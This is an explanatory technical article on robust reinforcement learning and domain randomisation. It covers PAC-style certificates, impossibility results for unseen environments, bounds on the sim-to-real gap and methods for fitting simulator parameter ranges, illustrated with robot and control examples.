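# Robust reinforcement learning and domain randomisation: what can be guaranteed outside the training environments

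## What a guarantee about unseen environments says

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Trials on real machines are slow and sometimes destructive, so engineers usually run them in a simulator. No simulator matches the real machine exactly, and behaviour tuned to one simulator can fail on the machine itself. Domain randomisation addresses this by changing the simulator's settings at the start of each training episode, so that one program has to cope with many versions of the environment. Robust reinforcement learning trains the program against the worst version in some set. Both methods aim for good performance in environments that training never sampled, and researchers try to prove bounds on that performance. These bounds differ considerably in which unseen environments they cover.

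### Environments, policies and returns

An environment is usually modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. At each step of a planning horizon of H steps, the agent observes the state, selects an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state (Steier, 2025, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*). The return is the total reward of an episode. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A memoryless policy uses only the current state, while a history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened so far, and either kind may randomise.

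For example, a small wheeled robot carries parcels across a room. Its state is its position, heading and speed, and its actions are wheel torques. It receives a reward of 1 if it arrives in time without a collision and 0 otherwise, so its expected return is its probability of success. The floor's friction, θ, determines how far the robot slides when it brakes. Changing θ changes the transition probabilities but not the states, actions or rewards.

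Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, call such a family a parametric MDP, in which each value of θ gives one ordinary MDP and J(π, θ) is the performance of policy π in that MDP. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls the same idea a contextual MDP. Friction and mass are standard examples of the context, as in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025). The robot cannot measure friction directly, but a history-dependent policy can brake once, detect the slide and slow down accordingly, which a memoryless policy cannot do.

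Training floors come from a distribution P over θ, and floors in use come from a distribution Q. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) also separates the training distribution from the evaluation distribution. When Q differs from P, deployment is out-of-distribution. Q may stay within the support of P, the set of floors that P can produce, and only make some of them more common, or it may produce floors outside the support, which training could never have included. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the older terms interpolation, for test parameters similar to those in training, and extrapolation, for parameters that differ from them.

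### Average, worst case and quantile

A policy performs differently on each floor, and its performance across floors can be summarised as one number in several ways. The average objective takes the mean of J(π, θ) over P. The worst-case objective takes the minimum over a set of floors, regardless of how common each one is. A quantile objective fixes a share α, such as 90%, and takes the highest level that the policy reaches on at least that share of floors under P. The table gives invented success probabilities for three policies on four floors.

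| Floor (friction) | Share under P | Dash | Steady | Crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet (0.8) | 50% | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Linoleum (0.5) | 30% | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Wet tile (0.3) | 15% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Oily concrete (0.1) | 5% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Average over P | | **0.86** | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Level reached on 90% of floors | | 0.50 | **0.80** | 0.60 |
| Worst case | | 0.10 | 0.20 | **0.60** |

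Each objective has a different winner. Crawl is so slow that it often misses the deadline, but no floor destabilises it. Dash does best on average because carpet and linoleum make up most of P, so its one-in-ten success rate on oil barely lowers its average.

*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) argues for the quantile. The paper concerns supervised prediction, where a model may face new hospitals or camera sites, but the argument also applies to reinforcement learning. A good average can hide poor performance on a large subset of environments, and optimising for the worst case tends to give solutions that are overcautious about rare events. In the paper's formulation, the quantile level α runs from 0.5, the median, to 1, the worst case. Even at α = 1, the objective ignores environments that have probability zero, whereas a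 minimum over a declared set includes them.

The quantile also has a weakness, because it ignores how badly a policy does in the environments it leaves out. In the table, Steady reaches 0.80 on exactly 95% of floors, so its results on oil do not affect its score when α is 95% or lower. At 96%, its score drops to 0.20 and Crawl wins. Conditional value at risk, which Schnitzer and colleagues mention as a training goal, avoids this by averaging over the worst share of environments. On the worst 10% of floors, Steady averages 0.50 and Crawl 0.60, so Crawl, the cautious policy, wins again.

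### Risk and confidence

Calculating the values in the table requires knowing P and the performance on every floor. An engineer normally has only a finite number of test floors. Proofs for this case usually take the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) form, which contains two separate probabilities.

Fix a policy π and a performance level J̃. Schnitzer and colleagues define the violation risk as the probability that a new environment gives less than this level:

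r(π, J̃) = P{ θ : J(π, θ) < J̃ }

For Steady at the level 0.80 it is 5%, the share of oily floors. An engineer who does not know P cannot read this figure off and has to bound it from tests. The PAC guarantee is then

Pr{ r(π, J̃) ≤ ε } ≥ 1 − η

The risk bound ε applies to one new floor, while the confidence 1 − η applies to the whole batch of test floors from which the engineer computed the certificate. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) explains that a guarantee needs ε because no sample of reasonable size rules out very rare cases, and η because any sample may be unrepresentative by chance.

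Suppose that after training, the engineer draws N floors independently from P, measures J exactly on each and certifies the lowest result. More than a share ε of all floors can fall below that level only if all N draws missed the worst ε of floors, and the probability of this is at most (1 − ε)^N. With 90 floors, the engineer can state a risk of at most 5% with 99% confidence (η = 0.01). Reducing η to one in a million, with ε still at 5%, takes 270 floors. Reducing ε to 0.5%, still at 99% confidence, takes 919. In the scenario bound in *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026), which applies to designs that an optimiser fits to sampled cases, the number of samples likewise grows with the logarithm of 1/η and in proportion to 1/ε.

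The 5% risk and the 99% confidence measure different things. The risk applies to each new floor, so a robot sent to a thousand new floors may fall short on about fifty of them while the certificate remains true. The confidence applies to the test batch, which the engineer draws only once. If that batch was the one in a hundred that misleads, the certificate is false for as long as the robot is in service, and the true risk could be 6% or 60%. It is therefore a mistake to read 99% confidence as good performance on 99% of floors, or a 5% risk as a 5% chance that the certificate is wrong.

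*On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems* (2024) illustrates the distinction by treating the violation probability as a random variable, redrawing the samples 800 times and plotting the results as a histogram. The mean of such a distribution combines the two sources of chance. For the robot with 90 test floors, it is at most 1/91, the probability that the next floor is worse than all 90 before it. But the mean doesn't show how bad an unlucky batch can be, which is what η controls.

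A real certificate may contain another probability, because J can itself be one. Schnitzer and colleagues tested a simulated drone in uncertain wind and certified a 0.71 probability of reaching its target without hitting an obstacle, with a risk bound of 2.7% at 99% confidence. Even in a wind condition that meets the certified level, the drone may fail on up to 29% of its flights.

The symbols also differ between sources. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (Alamo, Tempo and colleagues, 2013) uses η for the permitted violation probability and δ for the probability that the guarantee fails. Steier's survey uses ε for a different quantity, the distance between the learned policy's value and the best possible value. Because that value is an average, a policy can be within 0.01 of the best possible and still fail on every oily floor.

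### Three claims of rising strength

The certificate from 90 floors covers new draws from P. Its proof works for any P, known or unknown, but requires that the draws be independent and that the engineer fix the policy before making them. Servedio illustrates a change of distribution with an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest. A less drastic change can also raise the risk. If the robot moves to a garage where 40% of the floors are oily, Steady's risk at the level 0.80 rises from 5% to 40%, although every one of these floors lies within the support of P.

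A stronger claim covers everything in a declared set. The set may contain environments, such as all floors with friction between 0.1 and 0.8, or distributions, such as all those within a chosen distance of P. For example, Crawl's level of 0.60 holds in the garage and under any other mixture of the four floors. Random tests alone cannot establish such a claim, because any finite sample can miss a rare bad floor. The proof also needs a model of how performance depends on θ. Somebody also has to declare the set, and if the real floor lies outside it, the theorem is still correct but guarantees nothing about the robot's performance there. Domain randomisation depends on a related coverage condition, roughly that the real environment is among the simulators or close to ones that training samples often enough.

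The strongest claim is about environments that were never declared. For the robot, this could be ice with a friction of 0.03, or a hazard that θ does not describe, such as a loose cable. People often mean something like this when they call a policy general. Nobody can prove the claim without a further assumption, because for any policy there are environments in which the claim is false.

### Two environments with identical training data

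Suppose the deployed robot reaches a glossy strip of a kind that was not on any training floor. It can cross the strip or take a detour that is out of sight of its sensors. In environment A, the strip is hard varnish and the detour is blocked, so crossing earns a reward of 1 and the detour earns 0. In environment B, the strip is oil and the detour is clear, so crossing earns 0 and the detour earns 1.

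A and B are identical until the robot chooses, with the same training data, layout and sensor readings. The policy therefore crosses with the same probability q in both, whatever the training method and however much history the policy uses. This gives J(π, A) = q and J(π, B) = 1 − q. The two sum to 1, so at least one is no more than 1/2, and in that environment the robot takes the wrong action at least half the time. A deterministic policy is wrong every time in one of the two. Training on more floors from P may change q but not the sum, so no certificate above 1/2 can hold in both environments.

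Adding a safe option changes the figures only a little. *Dynamics of Hidden Learning Structure* (2026) gives a version of the argument in which an action a between −1 and 1 is worth a − a² in one future and −a − a² in the other. Doing nothing (a = 0) guarantees zero in both, and no rule based on the shared past can guarantee more. Similarly, a robot that stops at the strip avoids the skid but doesn't deliver the parcel.

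*On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result that applies even when deployment environments come from the training distribution. Its example is a set of single-state environments, each of which rewards a different action. If environment i has probability p_i, any fixed policy falls short of the best achievable value by at least 1 − max p_i on average, which is 1/2 for two equally likely environments and close to 1 for many equally likely ones. It is still possible to find a policy close to the best average over the distribution. A policy can therefore have a certified performance level and still have a large regret, which is the gap between its performance and the best possible in that particular environment.

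The problem changes if the robot can keep interacting with the real environment. A robot that crosses once and skids can take the detour from then on, so the impossibility applies only to the first encounter, or to every encounter if a mistake wrecks the robot. The benefit of prior training can be limited in this setting. Ye and colleagues construct a class of problems in which even exact knowledge of the distribution reduces long-run regret by at most a constant factor.

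A guarantee for the first encounter requires an assumption that excludes A or B. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes smoothness, meaning that for every policy, performance in two tasks differs by at most L times the distance between them. A policy that always crosses scores 1 in A and 0 in B, so under this assumption two such environments cannot lie close together. The strength of the guarantee depends on L. Steady loses 0.60 between friction 0.3 and friction 0.1, so L must be at least 3 per unit of friction. With L = 3, Crawl's score of 0.60 on oil guarantees at least 0.39 on ice at 0.03. Steady's 0.20 guarantees nothing, because the bound falls below zero. The paper warns that smoothness may fail where tasks differ by abrupt structural changes, and a wheel's transition from gripping to sliding may be such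 a change.

Training data cannot show whether such an assumption holds, because A and B produce the same data. Support for it has to come from elsewhere, such as the physics of braking. Supervised learning has a closely related problem, and Eastwood and colleagues describe structural assumptions about possible shifts there as often difficult to justify and impossible to test. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) points out that an example that never appeared in training may carry any label, so one can always construct a new domain on which a given method does badly.

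Plausible assumptions can also be too weak to support a guarantee. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) recounts impossibility theorems for a learner with labelled data from one domain and only unlabelled data from another. The learner can fail even when the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same and a single predictor does well in both domains. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, find something similar for MDPs. They construct cases in which no algorithm can find a policy that generalises using a reasonable number of queries, even though the environments have highly similar rewards and transitions and share one policy that is nearly optimal from the starting state. Their positive result requires a shared policy that is nearly optimal from every state, and deterministic transitions that are the same in all the environments.

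## Domain randomisation and the bound on the sim-to-real gap

An engineer who uses domain randomisation trains one policy in many simulators, without first identifying the real environment. This approach relies on the coverage condition, which requires the training distribution P to produce the real environment, or something close to it, often enough. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) proved a bound on the sim-to-real gap, the regret of the trained policy in the real environment, when this condition holds.

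### The training loop

The engineer first builds a simulator and calibrates it against the real machine. Calibration leaves some quantities uncertain, such as friction, mass or sensor noise, and the engineer gives each one a range. The simplest P draws every quantity uniformly from its range. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a parameter value θ from P and set the simulator to it.
2. Run the current policy for one episode, with θ fixed and hidden from the policy.
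3. Record the states, actions and rewards.
4. After a batch of episodes, adjust the policy to raise its average return over the batch.

When the average stops improving, the engineer copies the policy to the real machine and trains it no further. Roboticists call this zero-shot transfer.

Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* that control engineers had already designed controllers for average performance over uncertain parameters, under names such as stochastic robust control. Domain randomisation with neural networks began in robot vision. In Chen and colleagues' account, Sadeghi and Levine trained a vision-based quadrotor controller in 2016 using only synthetic scenes with heavily varied rendering settings. Tobin and colleagues used the name "domain randomization" in the title of a 2017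 paper. By 2018 the method had spread from images to physics. Peng and colleagues randomised the dynamics of a simulated robot, and OpenAI trained a robot hand entirely in simulation to manipulate objects, varying friction coefficients as well as the objects' appearance.

The loop has changed little since. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (Xu and Tran, 2026) uses it for a motorised cart that swings a pendulum upright, and gradually widens the parameter ranges during training. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies it to language-model agents that call software tools, with noisy text in place of sensor noise and temporary tool failures in place of mismatched dynamics.

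### Latent MDPs and the role of memory

Chen and colleagues model the training loop as a latent MDP, a set of M MDPs with the same states, actions and starting state but different transition probabilities. In each episode, the agent interacts for H steps with one of these MDPs, chosen at random at the start, without knowing which one it is.

Let J*(θ) be the best achievable return in simulator θ. Chen and colleagues take P to be uniform and assume that training finds the policy with the highest average return:

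π_DR = argmax over π of (1/M) Σᵢ J(π, θᵢ)

The sim-to-real gap is then J*(θ_real) − J(π_DR, θ_real). With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, it cannot exceed H.

The best policy for a single known MDP needs no memory, because the current state contains everything relevant to the future. In a latent MDP, the best policy generally depends on the history, because past transitions also carry information about which simulator the agent is in. Suppose a machine has two buttons, only one of which gives a reward of 1 per press, and the rewarded button differs between two simulators. Over 1,000 steps, a memoryless policy loses at least 500 in one of the simulators, for the same reason as the robot at the glossy strip. A policy with memory can press left once, switch if it gets no reward, and lose at most 1.

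*RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon et al., 2021) shows that with M simulators, the best memoryless policy achieves at least 1/M of the average return of the best history-dependent policy. The best policy for whichever simulator offers the highest return is enough to meet this bound. In the two-button example, the memoryless policy earns 500 on average and the history-dependent policy earns 999.5, so the memoryless policy is only just above the bound of one half. With ten simulators, the bound drops to 10%.

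A controller may also need memory to work at all. Fujinami and colleagues consider a system whose deviation x from its target follows x_{t+1} = a·x_t + u_t, where u is the control input and a is either 1.1 or −1.1. Without control, the deviation grows by 10% at each step. A memoryless linear controller u_t = k·x_t stabilises the system only if |a + k| < 1. This requires k between −2.1 and −0.1 for a = 1.1, and between 0.1 and 2.1 for a = −1.1, so no single k works for both. The controller u_t = −0.21·x_{t−1}, which uses the previous state, stabilises both, and the deviation eventually shrinks by about 15% per step. In either system the previous state has the same sign as a·x_t, so the input partly cancels a·x_t and makes the next deviation smaller.

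Engineers often implement this memory with a recurrent neural network, which passes numbers forward from each step to the next. This lets the network infer properties of the current environment during an episode, as the parcel robot does by braking once.

### From a good average to a single environment

Training maximises an average over simulators, but the robot will face only one real environment. Chen and colleagues connect the two with a lemma. Suppose some base policy π̂ falls short of the optimum by at most C in every simulator θᵢ, meaning J*(θᵢ) − J(π̂, θᵢ) ≤ C. Then the sim-to-real gap of π_DR is at most MC.

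The proof uses the fact that π̂ has an average loss of at most C over the M simulators. The values J*(θᵢ) do not depend on the policy, so π_DR, which has the highest average return, also has the lowest average loss. Its average loss is therefore at most C, and its losses sum to at most MC. No policy can beat the best achievable value, so no loss is negative, and the loss in any one simulator is at most MC. The real environment is one of the M simulators, so the bound applies there too.

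With M = 10 and C = 2, the total loss across the simulators is at most 20, and so is the gap. The policy might lose 2 in each simulator, or nothing in nine and 20 in the tenth, which could be the real one. Domain randomisation can choose a policy whose loss is close to this bound, so the factor M is not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose the base policy loses 2 in every simulator, and the only alternative loses nothing in nine and 19 in the tenth. Domain randomisation prefers the alternative because its average loss is 1.9, while worst-case training would choose the base policy.

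The same argument works when P is not uniform. If P assigns probability p to the real environment, then p times the loss there is at most C, so the gap is at most C/p. If the real environment makes up 10% of training, the bound is again 20, and if it makes up 1%, the bound is 200. A useful bound therefore requires training to sample the real environment reasonably often, not just to include it among the simulators.

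The bound holds whichever simulator in the declared set is the real environment, and it also holds for any deployment distribution Q over that set.

### Bounds for a finite number of simulators

The remaining step is to find a base policy with a small C. This policy is used only in the proof, so nobody has to train or run it. Chen and colleagues assume that every simulator has a diameter of at most D, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average with the right policy. This assumption excludes simulators in which the agent can make mistakes it cannot undo.

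The paper also shows what happens without the assumption. The agent first chooses one of M doors. One door leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and the others lead to states that give no reward. The agent can never leave the state it enters. Each simulator has a different rewarding door. With 10 doors and 1,000 steps, choosing the rewarding door gives a total reward of 998, since the first two steps give none. A policy that picks a door at random gets 99.8 on average, about 898 less than the best policy in every simulator. Memory doesn't help, because the agent learns which simulator it is in only after making a choice it can't reverse.

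With a bounded diameter, the easiest case is a set of separated simulators. For any two of them there is some state and action at which their next-state probabilities differ by at least δ, summed over all next states. The base policy takes two candidates, travels to the state where they differ most, tries the distinguishing action many times and discards the candidate that fits the outcomes worse. After M − 1 such rounds one candidate remains, and the policy follows the optimal behaviour for it. Travelling is slow at first, because the policy doesn't know which simulator's routes are correct and has to try each one for 2D steps in turn. Exploration takes on the order of DM² steps multiplied by the number of trials per round. The lemma contributes another factor of M. For S states, this gives

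gap = O( D M³ log(MH) log²(SMH/δ) / δ⁴ )

where O(·) hides a constant factor. The gap grows only with powers of log H, so the loss per step approaches zero quickly as the horizon lengthens.

Without separation, two simulators may be too similar to tell apart, but confusing similar simulators also costs little. Here the base policy is optimistic. It follows the optimal behaviour for the candidate with the highest predicted reward per step, and discards that candidate once the observed transitions stray too far from its predictions. While a candidate survives, the reward stays close to the prediction, which is at least as high as the best reward in the real environment as long as the policy has not wrongly discarded the real one. This gives C = O(D√(MH log(MH))), and the lemma turns it into

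gap = O( D √(M³ H log(MH)) )

Chen and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any history-dependent policy, there is a set of M simulators, including a real environment, for which the gap is at least of order √(DMH). The result requires at least 100 simulators, at least 10 actions, a horizon of at least DM, and some conditions on D and S. The √(MH) part comes from a problem with M slot-machine arms, one of which pays slightly more than the rest. Detecting an advantage of size e takes about 1/e² pulls of each arm, so H pulls shared among M arms are too few to detect an advantage of about √(M/H). Missing that advantage for H steps loses about √(MH) in reward. Slow travel between states adds the factor √D.

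The upper and lower bounds both grow as √H, apart from logarithms, but they differ by a factor of about M√D, which is about 630 for 100 simulators (M) with a diameter (D) of 40. The true dependence on the number of simulators could therefore be much weaker than M^1.5.

These results describe how the gap grows but rarely give a useful figure for a particular robot. With ten simulators, a diameter of 10 and a hidden constant of 1, the bound without separation stays above H, the largest possible loss, until the horizon reaches about 1.7 million steps. At the control step of 0.01 seconds that Xu and Tran use, this is 4.6 hours of continuous operation, whereas their training episodes for balancing the pendulum last 20 seconds. At 100 million steps, the bound still allows a loss of about 14% of H. The bound for separated simulators is uninformative at these horizons because, with δ = 0.1, the factor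 DM³/δ⁴ alone is 100 million.

Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, later tightened the bound for the separated case by noticing that the original proof uses more trials per round than its inequality requires. With fewer trials, log²(SMH/δ) becomes log²(S/δ²), and the bound grows with log H instead of log³H. For 100 states, ten simulators, δ = 0.1 and 100 million steps, the new bound is nine times smaller. The factor M³ remains. Fickinger and colleagues attribute the poor scaling partly to uniform sampling, which ignores any data from the real system, and their paper is mainly about fitting P to such data.

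### Continuous ranges of parameters

When friction can take any value in an interval, the probability of drawing exactly the real value is zero, and the bound C/p becomes infinite. Chen and colleagues therefore count simulators near the real one as well. Let p(κ) be the probability that P produces a simulator within distance κ of the real environment. Their smoothness condition requires that, within some neighbourhood of the real environment, the return of π_DR changes by at most L times the distance between simulators. The lemma then becomes

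gap ≤ C / p(κ) + Lκ

for any κ small enough to stay inside the neighbourhood. In the full theorem, C is of order D√(d·H·log(H·N)), where d and N measure how complex the set of simulators is. For simulators that are linear combinations of a few known models, d and log N grow roughly with the number of those models, so an infinite set need not have an infinite C.

The printed proof also has a gap. One step uses the best achievable value in the real environment, but the base policy's loss is guaranteed to be small only relative to the best value in each sampled simulator. To repair the step, the proof must also assume that the best achievable value changes slowly near the real environment, and L has to cover both changes.

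Chen and colleagues use an example in the same paper to show that the gap can grow linearly with H, and the example also shows why the repair matters. It has one state, two actions and 4H + 5 simulators, which is 4,005 when H = 1,000. Action 1 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 2 gives between 0 and 0.25 in every simulator except the last, where it gives 1. Trying action 2 once loses about 0.25 or more in 4,004 of the simulators. In the last it could gain at most 500, but that simulator has a probability of only 1 in 4,005, so the expected gain is below 0.13. The best policy on average therefore never tries action 2. If the last simulator is the real environment, that policy collects a total reward of 500 where 1,000 was possible.

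Yet this policy's return is 500 in every simulator, so it is perfectly smooth. A base policy that tries action 2 once and then keeps the better action loses less than 0.5 in every simulator. The gap is actually 500, whereas a bound that required only a smooth policy return would put it at no more than 0.5 once κ was wide enough to include all the simulators. The added requirement fails because the best achievable value jumps from 500 in the other simulators to 1,000 in the last. The policy had enough memory to identify the last simulator with a single test step, but taking that step would not have raised its average return.

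With the repaired condition, reducing κ raises the first term of the bound and lowers the second. Suppose friction is uniform between 0.1 and 0.8, the real value is 0.45, C = 2, and L = 70 units of return per unit of friction. A window of κ = 0.1 on either side of the real value has probability 0.2/0.7, or about 29%, so the bound is 7 + 7 = 14. At κ = 0.01, the bound is 70 + 0.7 = 70.7.

No policy can lose more than 1,000 over 1,000 steps, so with C = 2 the bound excludes nothing once p(κ) drops below 0.2%. This happens easily with several parameters. If five independent parameters must each fall within a window covering about 29% of their range, the joint probability is about 0.19% and C/p is about 1,050. Widening the ranges makes them more likely to include the real environment, but it also makes training near that environment rarer. Doubling all five ranges multiplies the first term by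 32.

The theorem also requires the real environment to belong to the set of simulators. *SPiDR* (2025) gives an example in which it does not, although every simulator is arbitrarily close to the real environment. The task has a cost limit as well as a reward. For any distribution over the simulators, domain randomisation selects the action with the higher reward, which breaks the limit in the real environment. A slight change in the dynamics may change a policy's return only slightly, but it can still move a cost from just below the limit to above it.

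### Idealisations in the model

Chen and colleagues treat training as an oracle that returns the exact optimum of the latent MDP, but a real training run stops short of it. If the trained policy's average return is within β of the optimum, its average loss is at most C + β, and the lemma bounds the gap by M(C + β). With M = 10, C = 2 and β = 1, the bound rises from 20 to 30. The increase is ten times β because a shortfall that is small on average in simulation can fall entirely on the real environment.

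Finding the optimum is also computationally hard. *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) gives a planning algorithm for separated simulators that runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential. The paper also shows that no algorithm can do much better unless the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture in complexity theory, is false.

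For linear systems with quadratic costs, Fujinami and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient-based training reaches the controller with the lowest average cost over the sampled systems, among controllers that use a fixed number of past states. The theorem requires the sampled systems to be close to one another, which they acknowledge may exclude systems that a single controller could stabilise. Training must also start from a controller that stabilises every sampled system at no more than eight times the optimal cost. To find one, they propose gradually lengthening the controller's memory during training. They describe the problem as generally intractable for arbitrary history-dependent policies.

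The model also allows the learner to run any simulator any number of times, so the bounds contain no term for the number of training episodes or for simulators not sampled during training.

Many policies in use differ from the model in other ways. The pendulum controllers of Xu and Tran map the current state to a motor voltage and keep no record of the past, so the theorems do not apply to them. The voltage also varies continuously, while Chen and colleagues assume finite sets of states and actions. Xu and Tran write that, to their knowledge, every bound on the sim-to-real gap under domain randomisation requires at least a finite set of actions. But Fujinami and colleagues cite recent work on how domain randomisation generalises in continuous control, so this may no longer be true of every bound. The model also assumes that the agent observes its state exactly. A camera image usually does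 not determine the state, so the theorems do not cover the randomised rendering with which the method began.

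## Choosing and fitting the range of simulators

The bound on the sim-to-real gap depends heavily on the distribution P, which the engineer must choose without knowing the real parameters. A narrow range may miss them, while a wide range forces the policy to handle many other systems, which lowers its performance and can make the task impossible.

### Ranges that are too narrow or too wide

*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with one uncertain number, a. The example adds random noise w_t with variance 1 to the earlier linear system, so that x_{t+1} = a·x_t + u_t + w_t, and the true value of a is 1.05. The controller is again u_t = k·x_t, and the cost at each step is x² + 1000u², which penalises control effort heavily. An engineer who estimates a at 1.01 and treats the estimate as exact will choose k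 = −0.042. In the real system, this multiplies the deviation by about 1.008 at every step, and the cost grows without limit.

The table extends the example to domain randomisation with several uniform ranges for a.

| Training range for a | Chosen k | Long-run cost per step when a = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 only | −0.042 | unbounded |
| 1.00 to 1.02 | −0.045 | unbounded |
| 0.91 to 1.11 | −0.14 | 120 |
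| 0.30 to 1.80 | −0.88 | 800 |
| 1.05 only (the best possible) | −0.106 | 112 |

Training on the range of ±0.1 around the wrong estimate gives a controller whose cost is only 7% higher than with perfect knowledge. Training on the widest range gives a cost about seven times as high as with perfect knowledge, because a controller that can stabilise a system with a = 1.8 uses far more effort than the real system needs. If the range is 2 or more units wide, no single k stabilises every system in it, so the average cost is infinite for every k and training cannot tell which k is better.

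### Hand-set ranges and automatic widening

Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025) write in *Provable Sim-to-Real Transfer via Offline Domain Randomization* that engineers using the original form of domain randomisation picked broad uniform ranges that looked reasonable for each parameter. The practice continues in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie, 2026), which varies the mass and length of a simulated pendulum by up to 25% in either direction. Choosing a range this way includes no check that the real system lies inside it.

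*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) describes a way to automate the choice, called automatic domain randomisation. The algorithm starts from a single simulator and gives each parameter a lower and an upper limit. At intervals, it sets one parameter to one of its limits and measures the policy's performance there. If the average performance is above a threshold, the algorithm moves that limit outwards, so the task becomes harder only as fast as the policy improves. If the average is below a second, lower threshold, the algorithm moves the limit back in.

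A conventional solver worked out which faces to turn, and the learned policy controlled the fingers. In ten trials on the real hand, the best policy completed half of a difficult sequence of turns six times and the full sequence twice. A policy trained with hand-tuned ranges completed neither. With only ten trials, the 95% confidence interval for the best policy's full-sequence success rate runs from about 3% to 56%. OpenAI had disbanded its robotics team by 2021, but in 2022 NVIDIA's DeXtreme project used a version of the method to train a different robot hand to reorient a cube.

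The widening rule depends only on performance in simulation. It finds a range the policy can handle, but this range may extend far from the real system's values for some parameters and exclude them for others. Some methods correct the range with feedback from real trials, but Fickinger and colleagues point out that these methods require repeated and potentially unsafe runs on the hardware.

### Fitting a distribution to recorded data

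Offline domain randomisation uses a fixed set of recordings from the real machine to choose P before training starts. Fickinger and colleagues describe several versions. DROID (2021) adjusts the simulator until its motion matches a single human demonstration, and BayesSim (2019) trains a model to predict a distribution over parameters from recorded trajectories. DROPO (Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki, 2023) fits the mean μ and covariance Σ of a normal distribution over θ. According to Fickinger and colleagues, DROPO transferred better than DROID, BayesSim and uniform randomisation on standard benchmarks.

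Suppose the recordings contain N transitions, each with a state s, an action a and a next state s′. The method chooses the μ and Σ that make these transitions most likely:

(μ̂, Σ̂) = argmax over μ, Σ of Σᵢ log E_{θ ~ N(μ, Σ)} [ p_θ(s′ᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ) ]

where p_θ is the probability density of the next state in simulator θ. Training then draws θ from the fitted distribution.

The expectation is taken separately for each transition, as if the real machine had a new θ at every step. In the one-dimensional system above, suppose that a has mean μ and variance v under the fitted distribution. The predicted next state then has variance 1 + v·x², where the 1 comes from the noise. The real machine has a single fixed a, so its next states have variance only 1. With enough data, the most likely v is therefore zero.

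Fickinger and colleagues prove this for general simulators under four assumptions:

- Regularity: the density of each next state is bounded and varies continuously with θ.
- Compactness: the search covers a closed and bounded set of means, and the covariance has an upper limit.
- Positivity: every distribution in the search gives each recorded transition a density of at least some fixed c > 0.
- Identifiability: the only distribution that reproduces the real transition probabilities at every state and action is the one concentrated on the true value θ*.

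They also assume that the real system belongs to the simulator family and that the transitions are independent draws, although consecutive steps of one trajectory are not independent. The first theorem establishes weak consistency, which means that the probability of (μ̂, Σ̂) being further than any fixed distance from (θ*, 0) approaches zero as N grows. The second theorem also assumes a limit on how fast the log-likelihood of a transition can change with μ and Σ. It establishes strong consistency, which means that the fit converges to (θ*, 0) with probability one.

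Some of these assumptions are demanding. Positivity must hold for every candidate distribution, including those concentrated on a single badly wrong simulator, though a weaker version in the appendix allows very unlikely transitions if they are rare enough. Identifiability fails if the data depend only on the ratio of motor strength to mass, because doubling both leaves the motion unchanged. The recordings must also cover the relevant behaviour, since a log in which the parcel robot never brakes contains little information about friction. For such cases, the appendix proves only that the fit approaches the set of distributions that explain the recorded behaviour equally well.

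The limit (θ*, 0) is a single simulator, so with unlimited data the method stops randomising. This is harmless if the mean is correct, but with little data the spread may shrink while the mean is still wrong. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose E-DROPO, which adds a reward for keeping the distribution wide. They tested it on a simulated robot arm with four unknown masses. The distance between the estimated and true masses was 6.19 kg for DROPO and 1.44 kg for E-DROPO with 20 recorded trajectories, and 3.35 kg and 2.28 kg with 40.

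This is weak evidence for E-DROPO. Its error rose when the data doubled, and nearly all the error comes from one mass of 167 kg. The true masses are also the exact midpoints of the search ranges, so guessing the midpoints without any data would have given zero error. The abstract claims more robust transfer, but the paper reports only the fitted masses and their spreads, not how a trained policy performed.

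### Consistency without a rate

A consistency theorem describes unlimited data, so it does not give the number of recordings an engineer needs. Fickinger and colleagues' argument doesn't give a bound that an engineer could compute for a given N, although they write that they provide "finite-sample gap bounds". They show that, after some number of transitions N₀, the fitted distribution puts at least a share α of its probability on or near the real simulator. For a finite set of M simulators, the C/p form of Chen and colleagues' lemma then bounds the gap by C/α instead of MC, which is the claimed improvement by a factor of M. But N₀ depends on the particular recordings and on unknown features of the real system, so the engineer cannot tell whether the data set is large enough.

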